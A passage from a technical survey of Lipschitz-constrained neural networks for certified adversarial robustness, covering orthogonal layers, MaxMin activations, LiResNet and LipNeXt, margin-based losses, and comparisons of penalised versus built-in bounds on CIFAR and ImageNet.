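Orthogonal weights preserve the gradient's length, but the activations between them can still shrink it. ReLU passes no gradient through a neuron that is off. If half the neurons in each layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly over all of them, its length falls to 71% of the original after one layer and about 3% after ten.

When gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers, an ordinary network can compensate with larger weights. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so its early layers learn slowly. This shrinkage, known as gradient attenuation, also limits the certificate. Gradients with respect to the input shrink too, so the margin changes much more slowly with the input than the bound allows.

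MaxMin (called MinMax in the GloRo networks) avoids this by sorting each pair of values. It turns (−2, 3) into (3, −2), whereas ReLU would give (0, 3). Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so a gradient passing back through it keeps its length. GroupSort generalizes MaxMin to groups of any fixed size.

In a network with MaxMin and orthogonal layers that never have more outputs than inputs, the gradient of the margin therefore has length √2 at almost every input, which is the rate used to compute the certified radius. The certified radius can still be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because the steepest direction may change between the input and the boundary.

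CPL and SLL can keep the gradient's length even with ReLU. For example, −|x| has slope 1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other. In higher dimensions, the layers keep the length when the neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, because each active neuron then reverses one direction. Otherwise, the gradient can still shrink.

### A residual block that is easier to bound

A better architecture can also help when the bound is penalised instead of fixed. The usual bound for a residual block x + g(x) is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that this bound is exact only if the change in g(x) has the same direction as the change in x. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the bound is usually loose.

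Their LiResNet architecture makes the inner part a single convolution with no activation:

y = x + Conv(x)

The whole block is now linear. Adding 1 to the centre of the kernel for each channel's connection to itself turns the block into a single equivalent convolution. Power iteration can then estimate the block's Lipschitz constant directly, so there is no need to add two separate bounds. A MinMax activation after each block makes the network nonlinear.

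The skew-symmetric matrix A from the Cayley example shows how much this can tighten the bound. Its spectral norm is 0.5, so the usual bound for x + Ax is 1.5. But Ax is perpendicular to x, so the exact constant is √1.25, or about 1.12. Over twelve such blocks, the usual bounds multiply to about 130 and the exact constants to about 3.8.

A plain convolution can compute anything a linear residual block can, but the residual block is easier to train because its direct path from input to output lets gradients through even when the convolution's weights are small. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained networks with 18 blocks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes). The plain convolutional networks did not converge, while LiResNet reached slightly higher certified accuracy than it did with 6 or 12 blocks. The networks still used the GloRo method with the EMMA loss, so their final bounds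 depended on training.

### Keeping the weights orthogonal during each update

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, trains its orthogonal weight matrices directly instead of computing them from free parameters. The matrices start orthogonal, and the optimiser only makes changes that keep them orthogonal. This technique is standard in optimisation, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson believe they are the first to use it for certification.

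Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. An ordinary step, X − ηG, would generally leave the set of orthogonal matrices. The optimiser instead keeps only the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG and turns it into a rotation:

S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2

X_new = X · exp(−ηS)

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

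Suppose X is the identity, G has the rows (3, 1) and (1.5, 2), and the step size η is 0.1. An ordinary step changes the rows of X to (0.7, −0.1) and (−0.15, 0.8), shrinking both columns. The rotation step turns the plane by 0.025 radians, or about 1.4 degrees, and preserves every length. LipNeXt uses a version of the Adam optimiser, which also takes earlier gradients into account.

Computing a full matrix exponential for every update would be slow, but large networks train with small steps. If the Frobenius norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops the exponential's power series after the squared term. It adds up to two more terms for larger updates, and computes the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1. SOC can't save as much computation this way, because it exponentiates the entire weight matrix instead of a small change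 to it.

Cutting the series short lengthens a vector by at most about two parts in ten million when the update's norm is below 0.05, but these errors build up over thousands of updates. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition of every weight matrix, X = UΣVᵀ, at the end of each epoch and replaces X with UVᵀ. This sets all the singular values to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix nearest to X.

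The optimiser also makes training steadier by going back every few steps to an earlier copy of the weights and applying half of the total rotation since then. Averaging the old and new matrices directly would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length.

These updates work on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. At each pixel, it multiplies the list of channel values by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the channels by one pixel, and multiplies by Rᵀ:

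Y = Rᵀ · shift(R · X)

Here X stands for the image's features, not the weights. By default, a sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions and the rest stay in place. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation. Each block mixes only neighbouring pixels, but information travels further with every block.

A shift moves numbers around without changing them, so it preserves length. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson argue that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions that do. This is true if the kernel is small compared with the image. To preserve length on a long row of pixels, a kernel (a, b, c) has to be perpendicular to copies of itself shifted by one and two places. That requires ab + bc = 0 and ac = 0, so only one of the three numbers can be non-zero.

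The shifts wrap around the edges, which hides where a pixel is in the image. LipNeXt makes up for this by adding a learned number to each position. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson suspect that a network needs some unshifted channels.

LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. When it takes the absolute value of half the channels, it is equivalent to MaxMin with a rotation before and after.

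These choices make LipNeXt fast for its size. On a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, while a network of BRO layers (BRONet) with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. Part of the difference is that LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, while the complex-number arithmetic in BRO's Fourier transforms needs more precision.

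### Training for large margins

A fixed bound does not guarantee useful certificates, as the rescaled CIFAR-10 network showed. A network that is 1-Lipschitz from the start can have the same problem. For the earlier training examples at 0 and 1, the scores 0.5 − x and 0.05 − x are both 1-Lipschitz and classify both examples correctly. But at x = 0, the certified radius is 0.5 for the first score and only 0.05 for the second.

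The first has a lower mean cross-entropy loss, 0.47 compared with 0.50. But if we multiply the scores by 100 before computing the loss, both losses are below 0.004, and minimising the loss does little to favour one over the other. We therefore have to match the loss to the size of the margins that a 1-Lipschitz network can produce.

A common choice has two settings for this, an offset m and a temperature t:

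loss = t · cross-entropy( (F(x) − m·e_y) / t )

Here e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the loss subtracts m from the correct class's score. A typical value of m is √2·ε·L, the margin required at radius ε. Lipschitz-margin training makes the same correction by adding this amount to the wrong classes' scores. But L is now constant, so training can lower the loss only by improving the scores.

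At radius 36/255 with L = 1, the required margin is about 0.20. The table compares an image whose margin is below this with one whose margin is above it, assuming only one serious rival class. The table's values show how strongly the loss pushes each margin up, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Offset | Temperature | Margin 0.1 (not certified) | Margin 0.6 (certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
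| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The offset makes training increase the margin on images that are correctly classified but not yet certified. A higher temperature makes it keep increasing the margin on images that are already certified. Brau and colleagues note that this raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

Training cannot enlarge every margin at once, because the certified radii of two images from different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between them.

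Lai and colleagues make a more general argument from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. They prove that low complexity limits how many training images can have large margins, and that a small Lipschitz constant limits complexity. But their limit on complexity grows with the length of the image vectors, and a plain grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. At margins a 1-Lipschitz network could realistically reach, their result rules out almost nothing, so it is better read as motivation.

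Their logit annealing loss spends less effort on images with large margins:

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · ln p

T is the temperature and p is the probability of the correct class, computed with an offset and temperature as above. The new factor, (1 − p)^β, comes from an earlier method called focal loss. If β is 2, the factor is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.0004 for one with p = 0.98.

They compared it with plain cross-entropy and with certificate regularisation on CIFAR-100. Certificate regularisation subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss, so it rewards larger margins without limit.

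| Loss | Median certified radius | Variance of the radii |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularisation | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 |

Logit annealing raised the median radius by 10% over cross-entropy. Certificate regularisation raised it by 7% but spread the radii more widely, which fits the idea that it enlarges margins that are already large. The median under plain cross-entropy was still well above the standard radius of 0.14, so cross-entropy does not always lead to tiny certificates, even though it sets no target radius.

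Losses designed for penalised bounds also work when the architecture fixes the bound. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson train LipNeXt with one such loss, EMMA. For ImageNet, they set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify.

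## Do penalties or built-in constraints certify more?

Built-in constraints certify slightly more in most published comparisons. But the networks in those comparisons usually differ in other ways, and the gap almost disappears where they are most alike. Lai and colleagues reported results for networks of similar size trained on the same images, in which a network with orthogonal BRO layers certified only 0.2 percentage points more of CIFAR-10 than one with a penalised bound.

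### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A fair comparison of penalties and built-in constraints has to match everything else that affects certified accuracy: network size, computing time, training images, activation, loss and radius. Each of these can matter more than how the bound is controlled.

Network size is the easiest difference to overlook when comparing layers. In a table that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compiled for their LipNeXt paper, a CPL network with 236 million parameters certifies 64.4% of CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 and a LOT network with 18 million certifies 64.3%, so the similar scores don't show that the layers are equally good.

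Matching the architecture is not always possible. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, reports that CPL layers were too different from SOC and Cayley layers to fit into the same architecture. The paper instead compares CPL with SOC networks retrained using the same loss, optimiser and learning-rate schedule as CPL, and with a reproduction of the best model reported by Cayley's inventors. Normalising the last layer greatly improved every method on CIFAR-100, so the paper does this for all of them. Doing it only for CPL would have credited CPL with an improvement available to any of the methods.

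Which network certifies more can depend on the radius. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, an AOL network with 136 million parameters certifies 64.0%, about seven points less than a LipNeXt with 64 million. At 108/255, AOL certifies 49.0% and LipNeXt 45.9%. AOL has lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), at 71.6% compared with 81.5% for LipNeXt. Raising the temperature in the loss also increases certified accuracy at larger radii and lowers clean accuracy, so the AOL layer itself may not be the reason for these differences.

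Even results for the same method vary between papers. Certified accuracy for Cayley on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 is 59.1% in one comparison and 61.4% in another, presumably because the networks differ. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better when the results come from separate papers.

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the methods, because the best choice depends on memory, computing time, architecture and radius. For a systematic comparison of memory, speed and certified accuracy, they refer readers to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* by Prach and colleagues (2024). They say it shows that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves performance. That study compares only 1-Lipschitz layers, so it helps readers choose a built-in constraint but not decide whether to use a penalty instead.

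### Results on small images

The table below compares two penalised networks, GloRo and LiResNet, with two networks that have built-in constraints, BRONet and LipNeXt. None of the four was trained on generated images. The LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt figures come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, who took the LiResNet figures from Lai and colleagues. GloRo's parameter counts are estimates based on its layer sizes.

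| Data set | Network | Bound | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | penalised | 2M | 77.0% | 58.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | penalised | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | built in | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | built in | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | built in | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
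| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | penalised | 83M | 53.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | built in | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | built in | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | built in | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | penalised | 5M | 35.5% | 22.4% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | penalised | 83M | 40.9% | 26.2% | 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | built in | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
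| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | built in | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | built in | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

GloRo and LiResNet both penalise the bound, but LiResNet certifies 11.4 percentage points more of CIFAR-10, by far the largest gap between neighbouring CIFAR-10 rows. LiResNet is about 40 times larger and has a different architecture and loss. Together, these differences matter far more here than how the bound is controlled.

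GloRo did about as well as the built-in constraints of its time. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, it certified 58.4% in 2021, while Cayley certified 59.1% and BCOP, an orthogonal convolution from 2019, 58.7%. GloRo had the highest clean accuracy of the three. On MNIST at radius 1.58, it certified 62.8% and BCOP 56.7%. These figures come from separate papers with different architectures and data preparation, so they show only that neither approach was far ahead.

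Among the newer networks, BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 is 0.8 points higher than LiResNet's on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet, and the two are equal on CIFAR-100. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, LiResNet is slightly ahead. LiResNet is the larger network, so size doesn't explain BRONet's lead at 36/255. The loss might explain it, since BRONet trains with logit annealing and LiResNet with EMMA.

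LipNeXt is a better match for LiResNet because it also trains with EMMA and follows the training recipe of LiResNet++, a 2024 successor. At 36/255, the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. The architectures still differ, however. Replacing LipNeXt's activation with the usual MinMax lowers the larger LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 result by 0.5 points, so the activation could account for about a third of the lead there.

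The 5.8-point difference on Tiny-ImageNet is the strongest evidence in the table for a built-in constraint. But if Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet themselves, they may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors would have.

### The closest comparison

Another set of results compares a penalised backbone (the main stack of layers) with six backbones that have built-in constraints. All seven were trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reprint the figures from Lai and colleagues. In the table, "Cholesky" is another map from free parameters to orthogonal matrices, and certified accuracy is at radius 36/255.

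| Backbone | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| SOC | 83M | 86.6% | 78.2% | 60.9% | 48.9% |
| **Penalised** | 83M | 86.7% | 78.1% | 61.1% | 48.9% |
| Cayley | 68M | 86.7% | 77.7% | 61.1% | 48.7% |
| SLL | 83M | 85.6% | 76.8% | 59.4% | 47.6% |
| Cholesky | 68M | 85.4% | 76.6% | 59.4% | 47.4% |
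| LOT | 59M | 85.7% | 76.4% | 59.4% | 47.6% |

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the penalised backbone certifies 0.2 points less than BRO. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the difference there is about 20 images. The random choice of test images alone gives each certified accuracy a standard error of about 0.4 points, and retraining the networks could change the results further. BRO is also slightly ahead at a radius of 72/255. At 108/255, BRO leads by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, and the penalised backbone leads by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100.

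The six built-in constraints differ more from one another than the best of them differs from the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the range from LOT to BRO is 1.9 points. A built-in constraint can also certify less than the penalty, as LOT does by 1.7 points.

This comparison is also imperfectly matched, because parameter counts range from 59 to 83 million and the backbones may not all have been trained with the same loss. If the results come from the shared architecture, where memory limits allowed far fewer LOT layers than BRO layers, depth may explain part of LOT's deficit. It would not explain the near-tie between BRO and the penalty.

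### Results on ImageNet

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, LipNeXt certifies about 8 points more than earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1 and about 3 points more at 36/255. LipNeXt and LiResNet have separate networks for the two radii, so the certified figures for each radius come with the clean accuracy of the same network.

| Network | Bound | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
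|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | penalised | 51M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | penalised | 83M | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | built in | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | built in | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | built in | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | built in | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

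At radius 1, the 8-point gap is between a LipNeXt with two billion parameters and a LiResNet with 51 million, about 39 times fewer. LiResNet is the only earlier network compared at this radius.

A rough calculation suggests that most of LipNeXt's lead over LiResNet is due to its size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also trained a narrower LipNeXt, with the same width as their 64-million-parameter CIFAR-10 model. It certified 22.9% at radius 1, while the billion-parameter version certified 30.0%. If the same ratio held on all 1,000 classes, the narrower network would certify about 16%, only two points more than LiResNet.

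At 36/255, the best earlier network without generated images is BRONet. LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more with 23 times as many parameters, but both networks have built-in constraints, so this gap isn't evidence for or against penalties. With generated images, BRONet certifies 40.7%, more than the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and only 0.5 points less than the two-billion-parameter one.

BRONet and LiResNet++ are the best-matched pair in the table, with 86 and 83 million parameters, and both use generated images. BRONet's certified accuracy is 2.4 points higher, and its clean accuracy is also higher. The built-in constraint may not explain the whole gap, because the losses and architectures also differ, but this gap is more informative than the 8-point one at radius 1.

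### A penalised bound that reached a lower loss

Kuang and colleagues report a result that favours penalties. On MNIST, they compared their penalty method, which trains a network towards a chosen product bound, with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. A penalised network with the cosine-sine activation had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest targets, from 21.5 upwards, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest.

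This comparison matched more of the conditions than most studies do. All the networks had hidden layers of 100 neurons and trained for 200 epochs on the same images, with the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. They all minimised cross-entropy, and the penalised networks added only the penalty to that loss.

Kuang and colleagues also kept every network from wasting part of its Lipschitz bound. Adding the same number to all ten class scores doesn't affect cross-entropy, but such shifts can use up some of the change the bound allows. They therefore had each network compute nine numbers and used a fixed, length-preserving matrix to turn them into ten scores that sum to zero.

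The activation was the main unmatched variable in this comparison. All four built-in layers used ReLU, while the winning penalised network used cosine and sine. A further experiment with a penalised ReLU network helps separate the effect of the penalty from that of the activation. This network had a lower loss than all four built-in layers only at the three loosest of the ten targets. The best built-in layer had a lower loss at the other seven, and at the tightest target the penalised network's loss was eleven times CPL's.

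They left out networks with built-in constraints and MaxMin activations because these took too long to run, but included them in an experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The Lipschitz bound in this experiment was 1, measured with a distance that each network learned. The table gives the training error for compression to 16 numbers.

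| Autoencoder | Mean squared error per pixel (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Penalised, cosine-sine | 22.66 |
| Built in, MaxMin | 27.29 |
| CPL | 27.30 |
| SLL | 27.30 |
| Penalised, ReLU | 28.29 |
| AOL | 28.61 |
| Sandwich | 30.49 |

Again, the penalised network is behind the best network with built-in constraints when it uses ReLU, and well ahead when it uses cosine or sine. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from the activation. Confirming this would require testing cosine and sine in a network with built-in constraints, which Kuang and colleagues did not do.

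A lower training loss also does not necessarily mean larger certificates. The table gives a rough radius for each average loss, calculated with the same estimate as in the earlier discussion of this experiment.

| Method | Loss, target 10 | Rough radius | Loss, target 100 | Rough radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 0.00031 | 0.57 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.11 |
| SLL | 0.00040 | 0.55 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 |
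| Sandwich | 0.00044 | 0.55 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.13 |
| Penalised, cosine-sine | 0.00055 | 0.53 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.13 |
| Penalised, ReLU | 0.0033 | 0.40 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.13 |
| AOL | 0.017 | 0.29 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 |

At a target of 100, Sandwich's loss is 2.5 times that of the penalised cosine-sine network, but the penalised network's rough radius is only 5% larger. The loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so a large ratio between two tiny losses corresponds to a small difference in margin.

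For every method, the rough radii are also largest at the tightest target, where CPL had the lowest loss. Someone who wanted certificates would probably choose an even tighter bound. The GloRo network for MNIST at radius 1.58 has a bound of 2.3, while the lowest target in this experiment was 10.

The experiment by Kuang and colleagues shows that a penalised product bound can compete with much more elaborate constructions on a small problem. It doesn't show that the penalised bound certifies more, because they did not measure certified accuracy, and test accuracy was nearly the same for all methods.

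### Strong networks combine the two approaches

GloRo penalises its bound, but much of its performance comes from MinMax, an activation that originated in research on networks with constrained weights. Replacing MinMax with ReLU lowers GloRo's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.4 points, far more than the 0.2-point gap between the penalised backbone and BRO.

In this comparison, MinMax seems to help mainly by letting the network fit the images better under a similar bound. The CIFAR-10 bounds are similar, at 18.9 with ReLU and 15.8 with MinMax, but clean accuracy is nine points higher with MinMax than in the ReLU network that certifies the most. MinMax does not consistently make the bound tighter. On MNIST at radius 1.58, the steepest pair of inputs found reached 94% of the bound with ReLU and 83% with MinMax.

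The comparison is imperfect because the ReLU networks for CIFAR-10 were trained for a radius of 0.155 and the MinMax network for 0.141, and the other settings also varied. The MinMax network also took about twice as long to train per epoch. Still, two versions of the same penalised method differed so much that it is risky to attribute a gap between a penalised ReLU network and a built-in MaxMin network to the constraint.

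The MinMax GloRo networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 also started training from orthogonal weights, another idea they share with built-in constraints. LipNeXt uses a built-in constraint to keep its weights orthogonal, but takes its loss and overall layout from LiResNet, which is trained with a penalty.

The mathematics overlaps too. Brau and colleagues show that one gradient step on the Parseval penalty, with a suitable step size, changes a weight matrix as follows:

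W_new = W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

This is also one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm, a standard way to make a matrix orthogonal. Each step changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so repeated steps take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

BCOP repeats this step inside the layer before using the weights, which makes it a built-in constraint. Parseval training applies the step through the loss, where it competes with the classification error, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from this competition and from how often each applies the step.

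### Choosing between them in practice

A built-in constraint has the advantage that its bound is known at every training step, so one can stop training at any time and certify with the current weights. This fails if the layer relies on too coarse an approximation, which can happen with SOC's truncated series.

With a penalty, training usually relies on an estimate of the bound, and the bound must be recalculated for certification. After every epoch, GloRo training runs power iteration until it converges, so an estimate that has drifted too low can be detected before training ends. A penalty may also leave the final bound slightly above its target, which can be a problem if an application requires a strict limit.

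With a penalty, training can settle on whatever Lipschitz bound suits the data. With a built-in constraint, the temperature of the loss plays an equivalent role. Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by a temperature of 0.1 multiplies them by 10, so the cross-entropy loss is computed as if the network had a bound of 10. Someone has to choose that temperature, whereas with the GloRo loss they choose a radius and the bound is learned during training.

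Penalties no longer have a clear advantage in computing time. LiResNet took 5.3 minutes per ImageNet epoch, about half as long as BRONet, but BRONet has 69% more parameters and took only about 17% longer per million parameters. LipNeXt is much faster than either for its size, partly because its optimiser adds at most five matrix multiplications to each weight update.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also tried to train LiResNet with 16-bit numbers, as they did with LipNeXt, but values occasionally became too large for the format, so they had to use 32 bits. LiResNet's loss contains the product of the bounds of all its blocks, which LipNeXt doesn't have to compute. All these times are per epoch, so they don't give the total training time.

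Both approaches need tuning. GloRo's settings include the training radius, the weight given to robustness, how both change during training, and the number of power-iteration rounds. Its developers had too many combinations to try them all, so they tuned the settings in order of expected importance. A built-in constraint has no penalty strength to tune, but it still needs an offset and a temperature, or a training radius if it uses EMMA. LipNeXt adds the share of channels to shift and the share that pass through the absolute value.

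A penalty usually requires fewer changes to an existing network. It works with any layer whose Lipschitz constant one can bound and differentiate, including ordinary convolutions and layers that change the number of channels. LipNeXt's optimiser handles only square matrices, so LipNeXt replaces the part of LiResNet between the backbone and the classifier with a simple pooling step.

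## What does the constraint cost in accuracy, and do data and scale repay it?

A common objection to Lipschitz certification is that a small constant restricts the network too much. If the scores can change only slowly, the network may fail to separate images that look alike and so make more mistakes even without an attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues wrote in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the best methods then available for limiting the global constant did not produce very expressive functions.

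Leino and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy directly by training ordinary and GloRo networks with the same layers apart from the activation. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Data set and radius | Ordinary network | GloRo network | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 0.2 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 8.7 |
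| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 0.4 |

The CIFAR-10 figure understates the drop in accuracy because the GloRo network used a better activation function than the ordinary network, which used ReLU. With ReLU, GloRo reached at most 70.7%, 15 points below the ordinary network. Accuracy fell very little on Tiny-ImageNet, probably because the ordinary network was weak.

By 2026 the gap had narrowed a lot on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with extra generated images, classifies 92.7% of the test set correctly and certifies 81.7% at radius 36/255. Yang and colleagues' ordinary network reached 93.8% using only the real training images, and ordinary networks pretrained on large image collections exceed 99%. On ImageNet the gap remains wide. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0%, while ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier from 2015 with about 25 million parameters,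 reaches about 76%.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

Some loss of accuracy at radius ε would be unavoidable if images from different classes lay less than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues therefore searched four data sets for the closest pair of images with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one pixel value. The data sets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

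| Data set | Usual radius ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes are far enough apart in every row once a few bad examples are excluded. In SVHN, these were two copies of one image with different labels and one very noisy image, out of 73,257 entries.

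The table does not settle the matter for Euclidean certificates. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.212 in only one value would have a Euclidean distance of 0.212, less than the 0.28 needed for radius 36/255. Real photographs differ in thousands of values, so their Euclidean distances are almost certainly much larger. The table gives little guidance for MNIST at radius 1.58, which needs a separation of 3.16.

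Yang and colleagues also proved that separation is enough. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class the score

score of class i = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r

and predict the class with the lowest score. For an image of a cat, the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. A perturbation of length r changes each distance by at most r, and so each score by at most 1. The cat score can then rise to 1 and the others can fall to 1, so no shorter perturbation changes the prediction. The theorem as they state it concerns a local Lipschitz constant. But the inequality in the proof holds for any two inputs, so each score also has a global constant of 1/r.

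However, one would have to know every possible image of each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on finite data sets do not prove that the underlying classes are separated, though very close pairs must be rare.

Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed a problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict. One feature usually equals the label. Each of many other features follows a bell curve centred on r for one class and −r for the other. The average of these weak features predicts the label almost perfectly, but an attacker who can shift each of them by 2r can make one class look like the other. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the first feature and is wrong whenever that feature is. Yang and colleagues reply that bell curves overlap, so these classes are not separated, and that the conflict arises only for perturbations of at least 2r. The usual radii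 on real images are far smaller.

### Can a 1-Lipschitz network represent a good classifier?

Béthune and colleagues (2022) argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent the same decision boundaries as ordinary ones. Rescaling an ordinary network's scores is enough to show this, but it can leave tiny margins. For two classes, a better score is the distance to the decision boundary, which Leino and colleagues used to prove their Theorem 3. This score preserves the boundary and certifies every input up to its true distance from that boundary.

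Limiting the constant to 1 therefore does not reduce accuracy by itself. Accuracy falls when the network must also have large margins. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, designed a single 1-Lipschitz architecture to test this. Trained with one loss, it classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly, about as well as an ordinary convolutional network. They could also certify 61.7% at radius 36/255 by training it with a different loss, but could not get both results from the same training run.

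Whether practical layers can actually compute such scores is a question for approximation theory. Anil and colleagues (2019) proved that networks with the GroupSort activation and suitably constrained weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, to any accuracy, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Their proof needs two properties of the family of networks:

- For any two networks in the family, the larger of their outputs at each input is also the output of a network in the family, and so is the smaller.
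- For any two inputs, and any two values that the Lipschitz limit allows there, some network in the family takes those values.

One can then choose networks that match the target function at pairs of points and combine them with maximum and minimum until the result is close everywhere. GroupSort makes this combination possible because sorting a pair of values gives both its maximum and its minimum. The theorem constrains the layers using the largest change to any one value rather than Euclidean length, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over immediately to Euclidean certificates.

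Murari and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. A residual block can compute the absolute value without shrinking gradients, as the CPL example showed, whereas plain ReLU layers with constrained norms cannot. Their theorem also requires a bounded set of inputs and a single output, and the networks may be as wide and deep as necessary.

Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for networks with several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes normally has. One solution is to use a separate network for each class. The difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores can then change at a rate of up to 2 instead of √2, so the certified radius for a given margin is 29% smaller. This loses nothing for separated classes, because Yang and colleagues' construction already allows for the higher rate. Its margin is 2 and each score has Lipschitz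 constant 1/r, so the certified radius is 2/(2/r) = r. Networks that approximate these scores closely enough can have a certified radius arbitrarily close to r.

The approximation theorems do not say how large the networks have to be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit for networks that fit their training data. With n examples of d values each and p parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

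√(n·d / p)

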